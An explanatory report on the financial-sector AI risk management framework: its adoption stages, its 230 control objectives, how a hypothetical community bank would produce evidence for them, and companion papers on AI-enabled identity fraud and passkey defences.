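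If the bank defines AI strictly, it might also leave such a simple agent out of its answers. It would then remain at the Minimal stage, with no extra objectives for its riskiest system. KPMG's description of the Initial stage could encourage this mistake because it refers to the type of technology, namely legacy systems and an absence of modern AI. The OCC's criteria avoid this mistake by disregarding technical sophistication.

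Assessing each use separately also makes changes easier to handle. Independent Banker reports that AI agents might eventually move money on customers' behalf. If the example bank's vendor added this ability to the chatbot, the bank could reassess the chatbot alone. Under CRI's method, it would have to repeat the questionnaire and would probably take on the last 37 objectives for the whole firm.

There is also a good case for a firm-wide stage. A bank needs only one AI policy and one inventory, so assigning these to a tier makes little sense. Completing a single questionnaire also takes much less work than weighing nine factors for every tool, which matters to a bank without specialist risk staff. ZwillGen stresses that smaller institutions can concentrate on controls that suit their stage and resources.

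General-purpose tools are a bigger problem for use-by-use tiers. If a bank gives every employee ChatGPT, its staff may use it in hundreds of ways, many of them without asking permission, and the bank cannot assign tiers to uses it doesn't know about. A cautious firm-wide stage at least commits the bank to rules that cover all staff, including those whose uses are not in the inventory.

The two methods reflect different views of AI risk. KPMG describes the FS AI RMF as treating AI as an enterprise-wide risk, which suits a single rating. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, because AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as credit and operational risk. On that view, a chatbot and a lending model may have little in common beyond the technology.

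The OCC's approach is better for deciding how closely to watch a particular tool, because a firm's stage contains no information about individual tools. The stage is more useful as a first filter on a long list of objectives. The example bank can use both by taking the 193 objectives for Evolving as its list, then applying them most strictly to the chatbot and the fraud model and more lightly to the drafting tools. CRI allows this because each firm chooses its own controls. FTI also varies the controls by tool in its own example bank, choosing vendor checks and performance monitoring for the chatbot but starting with an acceptable use policy for ChatGPT.

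## The matrix of 230 control objectives

After the questionnaire, a firm turns to the Risk and Control Matrix, a table of all 230 control objectives. CRI distributes it as a spreadsheet, so a firm can sort the rows or filter them to show only those for its own stage. The community bank with the chatbot, which is at the Evolving stage, would then see 193 objectives.

### From GV to GV-1.1.1

CRI kept NIST's structure for the top three levels of the matrix and added its own objectives at the fourth. KPMG illustrates the levels with the objective on AI laws and regulations:

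| Identifier | Level | Name | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV | Function | Govern | The firm has a culture of managing risk | NIST |
| GV-1 | Category | Establishing Key Policies & Processes | The firm has clear, working policies and procedures for AI risk | NIST |
| GV-1.1 | Sub-category | Legal & Regulatory Compliance | The firm understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI | NIST |
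| GV-1.1.1 | Control objective | AI Legal, Regulatory, & Policy Integration | The firm monitors the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply to its AI, and builds them into its policies and operations | CRI |

GV-1.1 lets a firm decide for itself what managing a legal requirement involves. In GV-1.1.1, CRI adds three steps: the firm updates its governance documents, brings its operations into line and verifies that it continues to comply. For example, if a state required chatbots to tell customers they are not human, a bank could read the law, file a memo about it and consider GV-1.1 met. Under GV-1.1.1, the bank would also amend its AI policy, have the vendor add the notice to the chatbot, and check from time to time that the notice still appears.

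GV-1.1 has at least six objectives, judging by the numbering. The law firm Taft, which summarised ten objectives from the matrix in Illinois Lawyer Now, describes GV-1.1.3 as procedures for validating that AI systems comply with the law, including audits and impact assessments. FTI Consulting lists GV-1.1.6, which covers the data life cycle and retention but falls under legal compliance, where a data manager might not think to look.

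CRI kept NIST's numbers, which makes the matrix easier to connect to other standards. For instance, a crosswalk that NIST hosts maps Govern 1.1 to the ISO/IEC 42001 provisions on an organisation's context, AI objectives and AI policy. A bank that wants certification under the ISO standard can drop the last number from any objective's identifier and look up the matching clauses in the crosswalk.

### What each row contains

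Besides the objective and its place in NIST's hierarchy, each row has four entries:

- **Risk statement:** what could go wrong. A firm may reword it to fit the list of risks it already keeps.
- **Primary trustworthiness principle:** the one of NIST's seven characteristics, such as privacy or fairness, that CRI considers most relevant.
- **Adoption stages:** the stages at which the objective applies.
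- **Implementation guidance:** practical suggestions for each stage. KPMG describes them as a starting point and not a full set of instructions.

The matrix does not list who is responsible for each control objective. CRI wrote the framework without instructions for particular roles because a multinational has departments for work that one person does at a credit union. Each firm therefore has to assign its own owners. A bank with a dozen employees and 193 control objectives could need several meetings to do this, and would probably assign most of the objectives to the same two or three people.

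The objectives differ in how much choice they leave. GV-1.1.1 leaves the method to the bank, but GV-1.2.3, in Taft's summary, is for the organisation to develop an AI acceptable use policy, meaning written rules on what staff may do with AI tools. This is closer to a control than an objective, since the organisation can meet it only by writing the policy. KPMG also blurs the distinction between controls and objectives by defining control objectives as "distinct policies, processes, or operational steps".

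### Where CRI added the most

NIST's framework has 72 sub-categories, all of which Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, matches to a separate set of AI controls. CRI's 230 objectives average just over three per sub-category, but CRI did not spread them evenly:

| Function | NIST sub-categories | Share of total | CRI objectives | Share of total | Objectives per sub-category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
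| Govern | 19 | 26% | 81 | 35% | 4.3 |
| Map | 18 | 25% | 47 | 20% | 2.6 |
| Measure | 22 | 31% | 59 | 26% | 2.7 |
| Manage | 13 | 18% | 43 | 19% | 3.3 |
| **Total** | **72** | **100%** | **230** | **100%** | **3.2** |

Govern gained the most by a wide margin. If CRI had followed NIST's proportions, Govern would have about 61 objectives, 20 fewer than it has. Measure is the largest function in NIST's framework but comes a distant second in CRI's.

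KPMG says that a sub-category generally contains three to five objectives, but the average in Map and Measure is below three. Map has 47 objectives for 18 NIST sub-categories, and Measure has 59 for 22. Some sub-categories about testing must therefore have only one or two objectives, while the sub-category on AI inventories, GV-1.6, has six.

This is probably because more than 100 financial firms took part in the work. Almost every firm can agree that it should have a policy and a responsible manager, but firms would find it much harder to agree on how to test a model, because a good test of a fraud model is useless for a chatbot. A bank also does governance work once for all its systems, which suits a framework that assigns one stage to the whole firm.

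The number of objectives is a poor guide to effort, though. A bank can write an acceptable use policy in a week, but testing a credit model for bias may take months and require data that the vendor does not want to share. A bank could make good progress through the 81 Govern rows by writing documents and still know little about whether its AI works. In predicting how examiners will use the matrix, Lowenstein Sandler warns that a bank with only a policy binder to show, and no system log, will have trouble defending itself.

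### What the objectives cover

The **Govern** function includes the AI inventory. NIST's sub-category is one sentence about having mechanisms to inventory AI systems. According to FTI, CRI's six objectives under GV-1.6 range from shadow IT (tools that staff use without approval) to an analysis of risk across all the firm's AI. At the community bank, a search for shadow IT might find a loan officer's private chatbot subscription. The wider analysis might show that the website chatbot and the drafting assistant run on the same language model, so one outage would stop both.

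Govern also covers human oversight. FTI gives GV-3.2.1 as the objective on policies for supervising AI, and American Banker describes the purpose as preventing "unchecked autonomous decisions". The community bank already has employees who review fraud scores. A policy under GV-3.2.1 would establish who may overrule a score and whether an employee who releases a suspicious payment has to record a reason.

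The main objectives on vendors are in GV-6. Under GV-6.1.1, a firm sets up a process for choosing AI vendors, with criteria for security, privacy, due diligence and contracts. GV-6.2.3 covers service level agreements, the part of a contract that might specify how quickly a vendor must fix a broken chatbot. CRI put other vendor objectives elsewhere, so an employee who filtered the spreadsheet for GV-6 would miss them. Under Manage 3.1.5, for example, a firm monitors its vendors' risks and whether they comply with their contracts.

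Under **Map** 4.1.1, a firm documents how it identifies and manages the legal risks of its AI systems, including those from data privacy, intellectual property and service providers. This objective resembles GV-1.1.1 and differs mainly in scope, covering the systems themselves rather than the firm's policies and operations as a whole. For a drafting assistant, the bank might ask whether the vendor had the right to train the model on copyrighted text, and who pays if a court decides that it did not. Under Map 4.1.3, the bank then tells the relevant people about the legal risks it has found and about changes in the law.

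A small bank could meet all three of these objectives with one quarterly legal review. Because a single control can satisfy several objectives, meeting all 230 is less daunting than it looks.

Map 5.2.2 has no obvious connection to law or technology. Under this objective, a firm consults stakeholders and uses what it learns to plan against harm. For example, before letting a chatbot answer customers' questions, a bank might ask its call-centre staff which ones customers most often misunderstand.

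**Measure** includes monitoring a live system's performance (MS-2.4.1) and an initial examination of its privacy risks (MS-2.10.1). For the community bank's chatbot, the privacy examination would mean finding out what the vendor stores from each conversation and whether one customer could see another's balance. MS-2.10.3 covers procedures for tracking people's consent and handling their requests about their data. These procedures don't measure anything, so the objective would fit better under Manage. CRI presumably put it in Measure because NIST's sub-category on privacy is there.

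Lowenstein Sandler also says the objectives cover bias testing, independent validation and the detection of drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Bias testing fits most naturally under Measure 2.11, NIST's sub-category on fairness. The bank would compare how often a credit model wrongly rejects applicants in different groups. If it finds a gap, it must decide how large a gap is acceptable, because NIST sets no threshold there.

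The matrix also has objectives on data quality and provenance, according to American Banker. Provenance is the record of where data came from. Suppose the fraud model's vendor trained it on card payments in large cities. The model might then flag a farmer's yearly purchase of a tractor as suspicious. A bank that had asked about provenance would know to test for such errors before relying on the scores.

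**Manage** contains the shutdown objective, which American Banker describes as designing mechanisms for the "rapid, controlled disengagement" of systems that perform inconsistently. It closely resembles NIST's Manage 2.4, which covers systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". NIST's phrase is the better test, because a bank should also switch off a chatbot that consistently tells customers a $35 overdraft fee is $20. A bank that writes its own shutdown rule should therefore define the trigger by the system's intended use.

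"Controlled" is a useful addition because switching off a system can also cause harm. If the community bank disconnects its fraud model on a Saturday, someone has to decide whether to let card payments through unchecked or stop them. The bank needs a fallback, such as a simple rule that blocks payments above a certain amount until Monday. The natural place to record this fallback is MG-4.1.6, which covers incident response.

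### What is new and what is familiar

CRI drew on a long list of earlier texts. KPMG names these among the main ones:

- from NIST, the 2024 supplement on generative AI (NIST AI 600-1), in addition to the NIST AI RMF itself
- from US bank regulators, SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk management, and guidance from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which regulators coordinate their examinations
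- from abroad, the European Union's AI Act, the Singapore central bank's guidelines on AI risk, and an OECD toolkit on AI in the public sector, prepared for the G7
- from standards bodies, ISO/IEC 42001 and CRI's own cybersecurity framework, the CRI Profile

KPMG labels NIST AI 600-1 "AI RMF 1.0", which could confuse readers who look it up, because 600-1 is the number of the supplement, not the main framework.

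With so many sources, a bank will recognise much of the content. The table compares some of the objectives with what NIST and bank regulators had already published:

| Subject | Already in NIST's framework? | Already familiar to banks? | What CRI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations (GV-1.1.1) | Yes, in general terms | Yes, from ordinary compliance work | The steps of updating, aligning and verifying |
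| AI inventory (GV-1.6) | Yes, in one sentence | Partly, from inventories of models | Unapproved tools and risk across all systems |
| Choosing vendors (GV-6.1.1) | Yes, in general terms | Yes, from vendor risk management | Criteria for AI vendors |
| Acceptable use (GV-1.2.3) | Not by name | Partly, from general IT policies | A separate policy for AI |
| Supervising AI (GV-3.2.1) | Yes, as a matter of defining roles | Partly, from review of model outputs | A specific objective on supervision policies |
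| Live monitoring (MS-2.4.1) | Yes | Yes, from model risk management | Little |
| Shutdown | Yes | Partly, from plans for IT failures | Speed and an orderly process |

FTI's example bank supports this reading. Many of the objectives for its chatbot resemble those that a bank already meets for models and vendors. The likely gaps are in employees' use of ChatGPT, where FTI points to data retention, documentation of vendor risks, supervision and acceptable use. Banks have built their controls around systems chosen, tested and installed for a set purpose, and they have much less experience with a tool whose purpose each employee decides.

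The matrix is most useful to a bank for general-purpose tools, even though it contains many objectives for conventional models. For a credit-scoring model that the bank already validates every year, the bank mostly needs to record which existing controls meet each objective.

CRI's fourth level also has a precedent in NIST's 2024 supplement, which put numbered actions below many of NIST's sub-categories. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, reproduces several of these actions. One of the reproduced actions, GV-1.3-003, is to plan tests of whether a highly capable model could misuse information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. This is very important for a company that builds such models but of no use to a community bank with a website chatbot.

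NIST also limited the supplement to generative AI, so it does not cover the bank's credit score or fraud model. CRI chose the actions that suit a financial firm, extended them to other kinds of AI, and assigned each a risk and a stage. This is mostly editorial work, but each bank would otherwise have to do it.

### No priorities within a stage

Each objective has only one primary principle, although KPMG acknowledges that several may apply. The choice of vendors under GV-6.1.1, for example, involves both security and privacy. Whichever of the two CRI filed it under, staff who filter the spreadsheet by the other will miss it. A chart of how many objectives a bank has met for each principle would also count it only once. A bank can avoid the problem by adding a column for secondary principles, which requires going through every row once.

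More seriously, CRI did not rank the objectives by importance. The stages determine which objectives apply to a firm, but all of those count equally. Suppose the community bank meets 180 of its 193 objectives and reports to its board that it is 93% complete. The board cannot tell from the percentage whether the remaining 13 are minor documentation matters or include the shutdown mechanism and the privacy examination for the chatbot.

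KPMG suggests that the risk statements and principles help set priorities, and it advises firms to draw up a roadmap that orders the objectives. But neither the statements nor the principles measure how likely or serious a problem is, and KPMG notes that the framework is not itself a risk assessment. The bank has to make that judgment for each of its own systems. It might start by preventing failures it could not reverse, such as showing customers' balances to strangers, and leave stakeholder consultation for later.

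CRI's decision is defensible because the importance of an objective depends on what a firm does with AI. Bias testing is urgent for a lender but much less so for a firm that uses AI only to summarise its own contracts. A single ranking for the whole sector would have been wrong for many firms. CRI could still have given a short list of objectives that every firm with a customer-facing system should meet first, which would have helped small banks in particular. The 21 objectives for the Initial stage come closest to such a list, but CRI selected them for firms that barely use AI.

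CRI does not claim that the matrix is complete. KPMG describes the framework as a supplement to a firm's existing risk management and says that it is not an exhaustive catalogue of AI risks or controls. A bank that meets every objective may still face a risk that the matrix does not cover, especially as vendors add new functions to their products. Conversely, some rows will not suit a given firm. The consent procedures in Measure 2.10.3, for example, may have little relevance to a tool that never handles personal data.

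### NIST's unfinished revision

CRI built the matrix on version 1.0 of the NIST framework, which NIST is now revising. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the framework. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for risk managers, has a new version number in its title, but NIST has not replaced version 1.0. On its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, which includes news from April 2026, NIST says it is revising version 1.0, which it still offers for download.

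The name change in September did not speed up the process. By 30 September, the day after the executive order, NIST had retitled its AI topic page "Super intelligence", but the menu still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Guides that their authors checked in October and November, including Saxton's, still used version 1.0. CRI's mapping to NIST was therefore still current in late 2026.

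If NIST revises its AI Risk Management Framework, part of the matrix's numbering could stop matching it. In version 1.0, Govern 3, the category that contains the objective on supervising AI, opens with a commitment to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST would almost certainly have to change that sentence to follow the White House's instruction. If NIST only rewrites the text, CRI can copy the new wording into the matrix and keep its numbers. If NIST deletes the category and renumbers the rest, Govern 6 on vendors would become Govern 5. CRI's GV-6.1.1 would then no longer match any NIST category, and the crosswalks to ISO and other standards would also need correcting.

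The objectives would remain in place, because CRI wrote them and is a private body that the Action Plan does not bind. A bank would still need a policy on who supervises its fraud model, whatever NIST calls the category. Bias testing is also fairly safe, since the White House did not list fairness or discrimination among the references to remove. But NIST could still trim its material on bias at the same time, and CRI would then have to choose between following NIST and keeping objectives that lenders need under anti-discrimination law.

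The reference to SR 11-7 is a more immediate problem. The Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, as Data Science & Engineering Experts note in their guide, so one of CRI's main sources on bank supervision was out of date within two months of the release. This makes little practical difference for conventional models, because SR 26-2 still covers validation and monitoring. But a bank that copied references to SR 11-7 from the matrix into its own policies should replace them and check whether the new guidance applies to its system, because regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from it.

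NIST may also give banks another framework to consider. On 7 April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile of its AI framework for critical infrastructure, which the US government considers to include financial services. The profile is for critical infrastructure operators in general, so it could partly overlap with the FS AI RMF. If NIST uses its framework's existing sub-categories, a bank could compare the two documents row by row.

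## From control objective to evidence: one bank's case

The Risk and Control Matrix sets out what a bank should achieve, but most of the advice on how to do it is in two companion documents. The Guidebook is the user manual for the whole framework. According to KPMG, it contains the adoption questionnaire with instructions, an overview of the matrix, and five appendices, including a glossary separate from the AI Lexicon. Lowenstein also mentions a Quick Start Guide for firms at an early stage.

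The Control Objective Reference Guide is much longer, at more than 400 pages. For each of the 230 objectives, it explains the meaning and scope and gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence. The community bank with the website chatbot, which is at the Evolving stage, would need the pages for 193 objectives, but it doesn't have to adopt all five controls for each one.

According to KPMG, the examples come with a warning that they are illustrative and following them does not guarantee satisfying regulators or auditors. Firms should also weigh the value of any piece of evidence against the work of producing it. FTI Consulting describes the guide more confidently, saying it gives the evidence "an assessor would expect", and the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) told the Financial Stability Board that its framework has "clear evidentiary expectations". A bank should rely on KPMG's more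 cautious description, because neither CRI nor a consultancy decides what an examiner will accept.

### Two objectives, step by step

The table traces each of two subjects from the matrix to a record. The bank is hypothetical, and its controls, tests and records are illustrations, not CRI's own samples.

| Step | AI inventory (GV-1.6) | Choosing vendors (GV-6.1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, in short | The bank knows what AI it uses | The bank checks security, privacy and contract terms before it chooses an AI vendor |
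| Control | Nobody may buy or switch on an AI tool until the inventory has an entry for it | Nobody may sign an AI contract until the bank has completed a written review |
| Owner | Operations manager | Compliance officer |
| Enforcement | The payment system rejects software invoices without an inventory number | The chief executive signs only contracts that come with a review |
| Test | Every quarter, the compliance officer compares the inventory with invoices, web traffic and vendors' release notes | Every year, an outside auditor checks that each review is older than the signature |
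| Record | The dated comparison, with any missing tools and what the bank did about them | The review, the vendor's documents, the auditor's findings and the signed decision |

Lowenstein expects examiners to ask which system enforces a control, and the row on enforcement reflects that question. The payment system enforces controls well because it works even when nobody is paying attention, whereas the chief executive's signature depends on one person remembering the rule.

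The owner of a control should not be the person who tests it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* requires auditors to confirm that the people who manage AI systems do not influence the assessment. This can be hard to arrange at a bank with a dozen employees, where a board member or an outside auditor may have to do the testing. The bank also needs to repeat the tests, since the OCC (2026) describes assurance to its examiners as evidence that controls continue to work.

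**The inventory.** Under NIST's sub-category, a firm allocates resources to its inventory "according to organizational risk priorities", so the drafting assistant may need only three lines while the chatbot gets a page. The chatbot's entry might include its purpose, the data it uses, its risk rating, the employee responsible and instructions for switching it off. myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-1.6*, a copy of NIST's guidance, lists incident response plans and contact details as possible contents. Waldman's *Finding Your AI North Star* (2026) also recommends recording dependencies and any AI inside purchased products.

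CRI has proposed going further, asking the FSB to mention an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, software libraries and data sources inside each system. If someone discovered a flaw in a widely used language model, the bank could use the list to check whether its chatbot runs on that model. Without the list, it would have to ask the vendor at the same time as the vendor's other customers.

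**The vendor review.** Before a bank needs a review form, it needs to know what to ask. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) quotes several questions from Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade association, including how the vendor trained the language model, where the data came from and whether it is out of date. Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* add a step that banks already know from other software. The customer obtains the vendor's audit report or certificate, looks for gaps that matter for its own use, and raises them with the vendor. For example, an audit report might cover data centre security in detail but not whether the chatbot can reveal one customer's balance to another.

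The auditor's yearly check shows only that the bank follows its own process, which is what GV-6.1.1 covers. To learn whether the chatbot is safe, the bank has to test it. Before launch, the bank could set up two dummy customers and ask the chatbot 50 questions. In 20 of them, a tester logged in as one customer tries to get the other's balance. The other 30 are questions about fees whose answers the tester already knows.

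Suppose the chatbot reveals no balances but gets three fees wrong. The bank has the vendor correct the fee data, repeats the test and files both sets of results. Together they would be more convincing than perfect scores alone, because they show that the test can detect errors and that the bank acted on them.

### When the vendor will not answer

The review is harder if the vendor does not own the language model behind the chatbot. The vendor may not know what data the model was trained on, and the model's owner may treat that information as a trade secret. The bank can then decide not to use the chatbot or find another way to limit the risk.

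CRI accepts that firms may be unable to show how an advanced model reached a particular output. It recommends compensating controls, such as checks on inputs and outputs, a staged launch and strict limits on what the system can do. The community bank could offer the chatbot to its own employees first and let it quote fees only from the published schedule. These measures work for behaviour the bank can observe, but they can't reveal whether the vendor keeps customers' conversations and trains new models on them. For that, the bank depends on the contract and on a right to audit the vendor, which a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get.

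Even an open and helpful vendor can make the bank's evidence outdated by updating its product. COSO, which sets widely used standards for internal control, points out in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) that performance shifts when a vendor releases an update. If the vendor replaces the chatbot's model in June, the bank's test results from March apply only to the old model, even though the file still looks complete. The bank needs a contract term that requires notice of such updates, and it has to ask the chatbot the 50 questions again after each one.

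Bankers seem to find this the harder problem. In April 2026, Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals which vendor risk was hardest to manage. About 35% chose ongoing monitoring, and 27% chose the transparency of vendors' models.

### When the inventory is incomplete

The inventory control relies on purchases, so it misses AI tools that nobody buys. If a loan officer photographs an applicant's tax return and uploads it to a free chatbot on a private phone, there is no invoice and no trace in the bank's web traffic. The quarterly comparison then shows no missing tools, and the bank records that it found no problems. CRI acknowledges that employees may get around controls meant to keep company data out of unapproved tools.

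Software the bank already owns is another gap. A vendor can add an AI feature to a document program in a routine update without changing the bank's invoice, so the compliance officer in the example also reads release notes, though vendors do not always describe new features clearly.

More monitoring would catch some of this, but the bank cannot inspect private phones. It could ask staff once a year which tools they use, and promise not to punish anyone who answers honestly. It could also give the loan officer an approved tool that does the same job. Either measure could do more to protect applicants' data than adding a fifth column to the inventory, though neither produces much of a record.

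### When the document exists but the control fails

According to the chatbot's inventory entry, staff can switch it off by calling the vendor's support desk. One Saturday evening the chatbot starts showing customers the wrong balances. The employee responsible calls the desk and finds it closed until Monday. The bank has an owner, a procedure and a dated record of both, but nobody has ever tested the procedure. A practice call on a weekend would have exposed the problem.

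Many banks seem to doubt their own arrangements here. Wolters Kluwer asked the same 230 people which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and 34% chose protocols for shutting a model down. Each person picked only one area, so these figures show where respondents feel their institutions are weakest, not how many banks lack reporting procedures or shutdown protocols.

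Human review can fail in the same way. The community bank's employees decide what to do about payments with high fraud scores, and the system logs each decision. If an employee clears 400 payments in an hour, the log will be complete even though nine seconds is too little time to review each payment properly. Wolters Kluwer's respondents named this tendency to defer to the software, known as automation bias, as the greatest human threat to AI safety, ahead of poor incentives, lack of skills and unapproved tools. The bank could test for it by adding a few obviously wrong scores to the queue and counting how many the employee catches.

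### The burden on a small bank

If each of the community bank's 193 objectives took half a day, one employee would need about 97 working days for the first round, not counting the repeated tests. The half-day is a guess, since some objectives take much more work than others.

FTI Consulting calls the work "a heavy lift" that involves governance, legal, compliance, technology, vendor management, human resources and the board. KPMG's plan begins with a working group from technology, risk and compliance, business lines and senior management. At the community bank, that group might be three people.

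Wolf & Company's *Survey Results* (2026) gives some idea of where such banks started. The firm surveyed 20 people at 17 community banks in February 2026, mostly before the framework came out. Half cited limited in-house expertise as a challenge. Only one person (5%) reported an AI programme that was both scaled up and governed, yet 90% had some confidence in their governance of AI tools. Nobody named reviewing vendors' AI as the top priority, although 30% said their bank used AI only ad hoc or inside vendors' products. The sample is tiny, and its smallest bank had $750 million, so the results may make the smallest institutions look better prepared than they are.

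Few small banks seem willing to avoid the work by avoiding AI. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026) reported in March that most banks saw doing nothing as the greater risk, partly because they feared becoming more dependent on vendors. But the community bank bought all three of its tools from vendors, so adopting AI may also make a bank like this more dependent on them.

Waldman advises smaller institutions to set up an inventory and a governance committee, then start with one or two limited uses, such as an assistant that answers employees' questions from approved documents. This is sensible for a bank that has not yet bought any AI, but the community bank already has a chatbot that shows customers their balances, so it should begin with the objectives that apply to that chatbot.

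### Who uses the framework, and who recommends it

There appears to be no public count of the firms that use the FS AI RMF. CRI offers the framework as a free download, so it may not know how many firms use it. The nearest comparison is CRI's older cybersecurity framework, the CRI Profile. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reports that nearly 50 financial institutions use the Profile, while the US has more than 4,000 banks. The AI framework could spread faster because Treasury has promoted it, but the more than 100 firms that participated in its launch have not necessarily adopted it.

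Kuehner-Hebert's September 2026 article in a magazine for community bankers is favourable to the framework. Dortch says that ICBA took part throughout the drafting and that the "community banks' voice was heard". Brendt Lauck of the advisory firm Eide Bailly says that community banks are "just getting their feet wet" with AI. Leslie Watson-Stracener of the advisory firm Grant Thornton values the common vocabulary and structure. Kuehner-Hebert quotes no one who works at a bank, so the article presents the views of the bankers' association and advisers but contains very little about how a banker works through 193 objectives.

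Most of the detailed commentary comes from firms that sell help with the framework. KPMG, which contributed to it, ends its guide by inviting readers to "Work with authors behind the Framework" and listing services from gap analysis to control design. Waldman's company sells compliance software, and the lawyers at Taft offer their help at the end of their summary in Illinois Lawyer Now (2026). Anyone can download the original documents and easily check these firms' descriptions of them. Their claims about how difficult the work is, or how much a bank will gain from it, deserve more scepticism.

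### The checklist charge

*230 controles de IA del Tesoro de EE.UU* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, calls it theatre to fill in the matrix without changing how a firm deploys its models. The author predicts that large institutions will hire consultants to tick all 230 boxes, while small ones will stay in a grey zone until they have an incident. The author would prefer software that prevents anyone from activating an agent with access to customers' data unless it has automatic logging, limited permissions and a named person responsible for it.

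The blogger offers no data and writes mainly about web projects and online shops. But the prediction is plausible, because each failure at the community bank still produced tidy paperwork. The framework's supporters share the concern. Lowenstein says the FS AI RMF "is not a checklist" and wants firms to build the controls into the systems that develop and release their models. The blogger would probably agree, but they differ on whether firms will do it when completing a spreadsheet is so much cheaper.

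CRI's reply is mostly about cost. It told the FSB that firms can use the framework to extend their existing technology assessments to AI instead of building a separate system. The community bank, for example, could add its AI questions to the vendor questionnaire it already uses for other software. CRI also praised the FSB for letting requirements scale with a firm's size, so that small institutions are not "crushed by compliance costs". The stages of the FS AI RMF serve the same purpose.

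Before writing *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (2026), Crichton, Reddy and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology independently condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 guidance documents into 258. CRI's 230 objectives are therefore about as many as a careful attempt to remove duplicates would leave. Like CRI, the paper recommends reusing existing software processes wherever possible. But it lists information overload, missing detail on implementation and one-size-fits-all advice among the reasons organisations struggle with AI guidance. CRI supplies the missing detail in the Reference Guide, which adds another 400 pages to read.

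Scaling and reuse reduce the effort involved, but they do not answer the main part of the charge because they do not show that the work prevents harm. A bank could reuse an existing vendor questionnaire and still launch a chatbot that shows customers the wrong balances.

No published study seems to have measured whether firms that use the FS AI RMF have fewer or less serious AI failures. Wolters Kluwer collected opinions about risk, and Wolf & Company asked about adoption. Kuehner-Hebert cites a Grant Thornton survey of 950 business leaders, in which 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. That comparison doesn't measure harm, and successful firms may simply integrate AI sooner.

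A proper study would need data on which firms use the framework and how often their systems fail, but banks rarely publish failure rates. The community bank can at least collect its own figures. If it asks the chatbot the same 50 questions every quarter and counts the wrong answers, it will learn whether its controls are reducing errors.

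## The four companion resources

On 26 March 2026, after Treasury's February target had passed, ABA Banking Journal reported that the FSSCC had released the final four resources. At least one may have been ready on time, since *Testimony of Paul Benda* (Benda, 2026) dates the main identity paper to February. Benda testified to a Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association (ABA), which co-wrote that paper.

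The resources on identity and fraud deal with criminals' use of AI, while those on data labels and explainability deal with banks' own use of it.

### Identity and authentication

A bank must verify its customers' identities when they open an account and each time they log in. Online, it often relies on a photo of a driving licence, a selfie, a voice or a code sent by text message. Criminals can now fake the photos and voices cheaply and trick customers into revealing the codes. They can also fool employees. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partnership to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks* describes a finance executive in Hong Kong who sent $25 million to criminals after they impersonated colleagues with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

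*Mitigating AI-Powered Attacks Against Identity and Authentication*, the paper for financial firms, groups ten tactics under three attack vectors:

- **Deepfake-driven social engineering and impersonation.** A criminal copies a face or voice to deceive a customer, an employee or an automated identity check.
- **Synthetic identity creation.** A criminal combines real details, such as a child's Social Security number, with invented ones to create a borrower who does not exist.
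- **AI agents as attack surrogates.** Software carries out the attack itself, for example by trying to take over one account after another.

Compliance Hub, a website for compliance staff, lists forged identity documents and attacks on liveness detection (the check that a selfie comes from a live person) among the ten. The site gives the wrong release date for the paper, so its list may also contain errors.

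Much of the concern stems from the cost of phishing. Help Net Security's *Financial groups lay out a plan to fight AI identity attacks* (2026) reports that language models can cut the cost of a phishing campaign by more than 95% without making it less effective.

Estimates of the total damage are much less certain. Deloitte projects $40 billion in AI-enabled fraud losses in the US by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. But the 2023 figure is close to all internet crime losses reported to the FBI that year, so much of it probably did not involve AI. Qasim's *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission* reports that the FBI counted $893 million in losses from AI-related scams in 2025. That figure is probably too low, because it includes only losses from victims who noticed the AI and reported it.

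The paper recommends several layers of defence, since no single tool stops every attack. One of the strongest is the passkey, which replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The customer's phone keeps the private key and gives the bank the public one. At each login the bank sends a random challenge, the phone signs it with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. The phone signs only for the bank's real web address, so a fake website gets nothing it can use. A scammer using a cloned voice can't talk the customer into reading out a login code either, because there isn't one.

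The paper also includes a maturity model, with steps for institutions at different levels of sophistication, because small ones often lack the money and staff for advanced defences. The community bank with the website chatbot could use it to decide what to do first. It might move its employees to passkeys, then offer passkeys to customers, and meanwhile add a second check to large transfers that still rely on text codes.

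Passkeys secure the login, but they don't stop a customer from being deceived. Butler (2026), in *AI-powered fraud*, points out that the biggest losses often come in correctly authenticated sessions. A customer who believes a caller claiming to be from the fraud department will log in with a genuine passkey and send the money.

The advice on AI agents is also less settled than the rest. ABA's John Carlson expects agent attacks to escalate, and Biometric Update's *Passkeys offer potential solution to increased deepfake attacks on financial services* notes that defences had to be recommended while the full extent of the threat was unknown.

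### Twenty recommendations for government

A bank cannot fix the whole identity problem alone. Government agencies issue the only authoritative identity documents in the United States, and few of these have digital versions. Regulators set the rules for identifying customers, and banks hesitate to use newer credentials until regulators confirm that the credentials comply. The companion paper for policymakers therefore lists 20 actions under four headings: identity verification, authentication, international coordination and public education.

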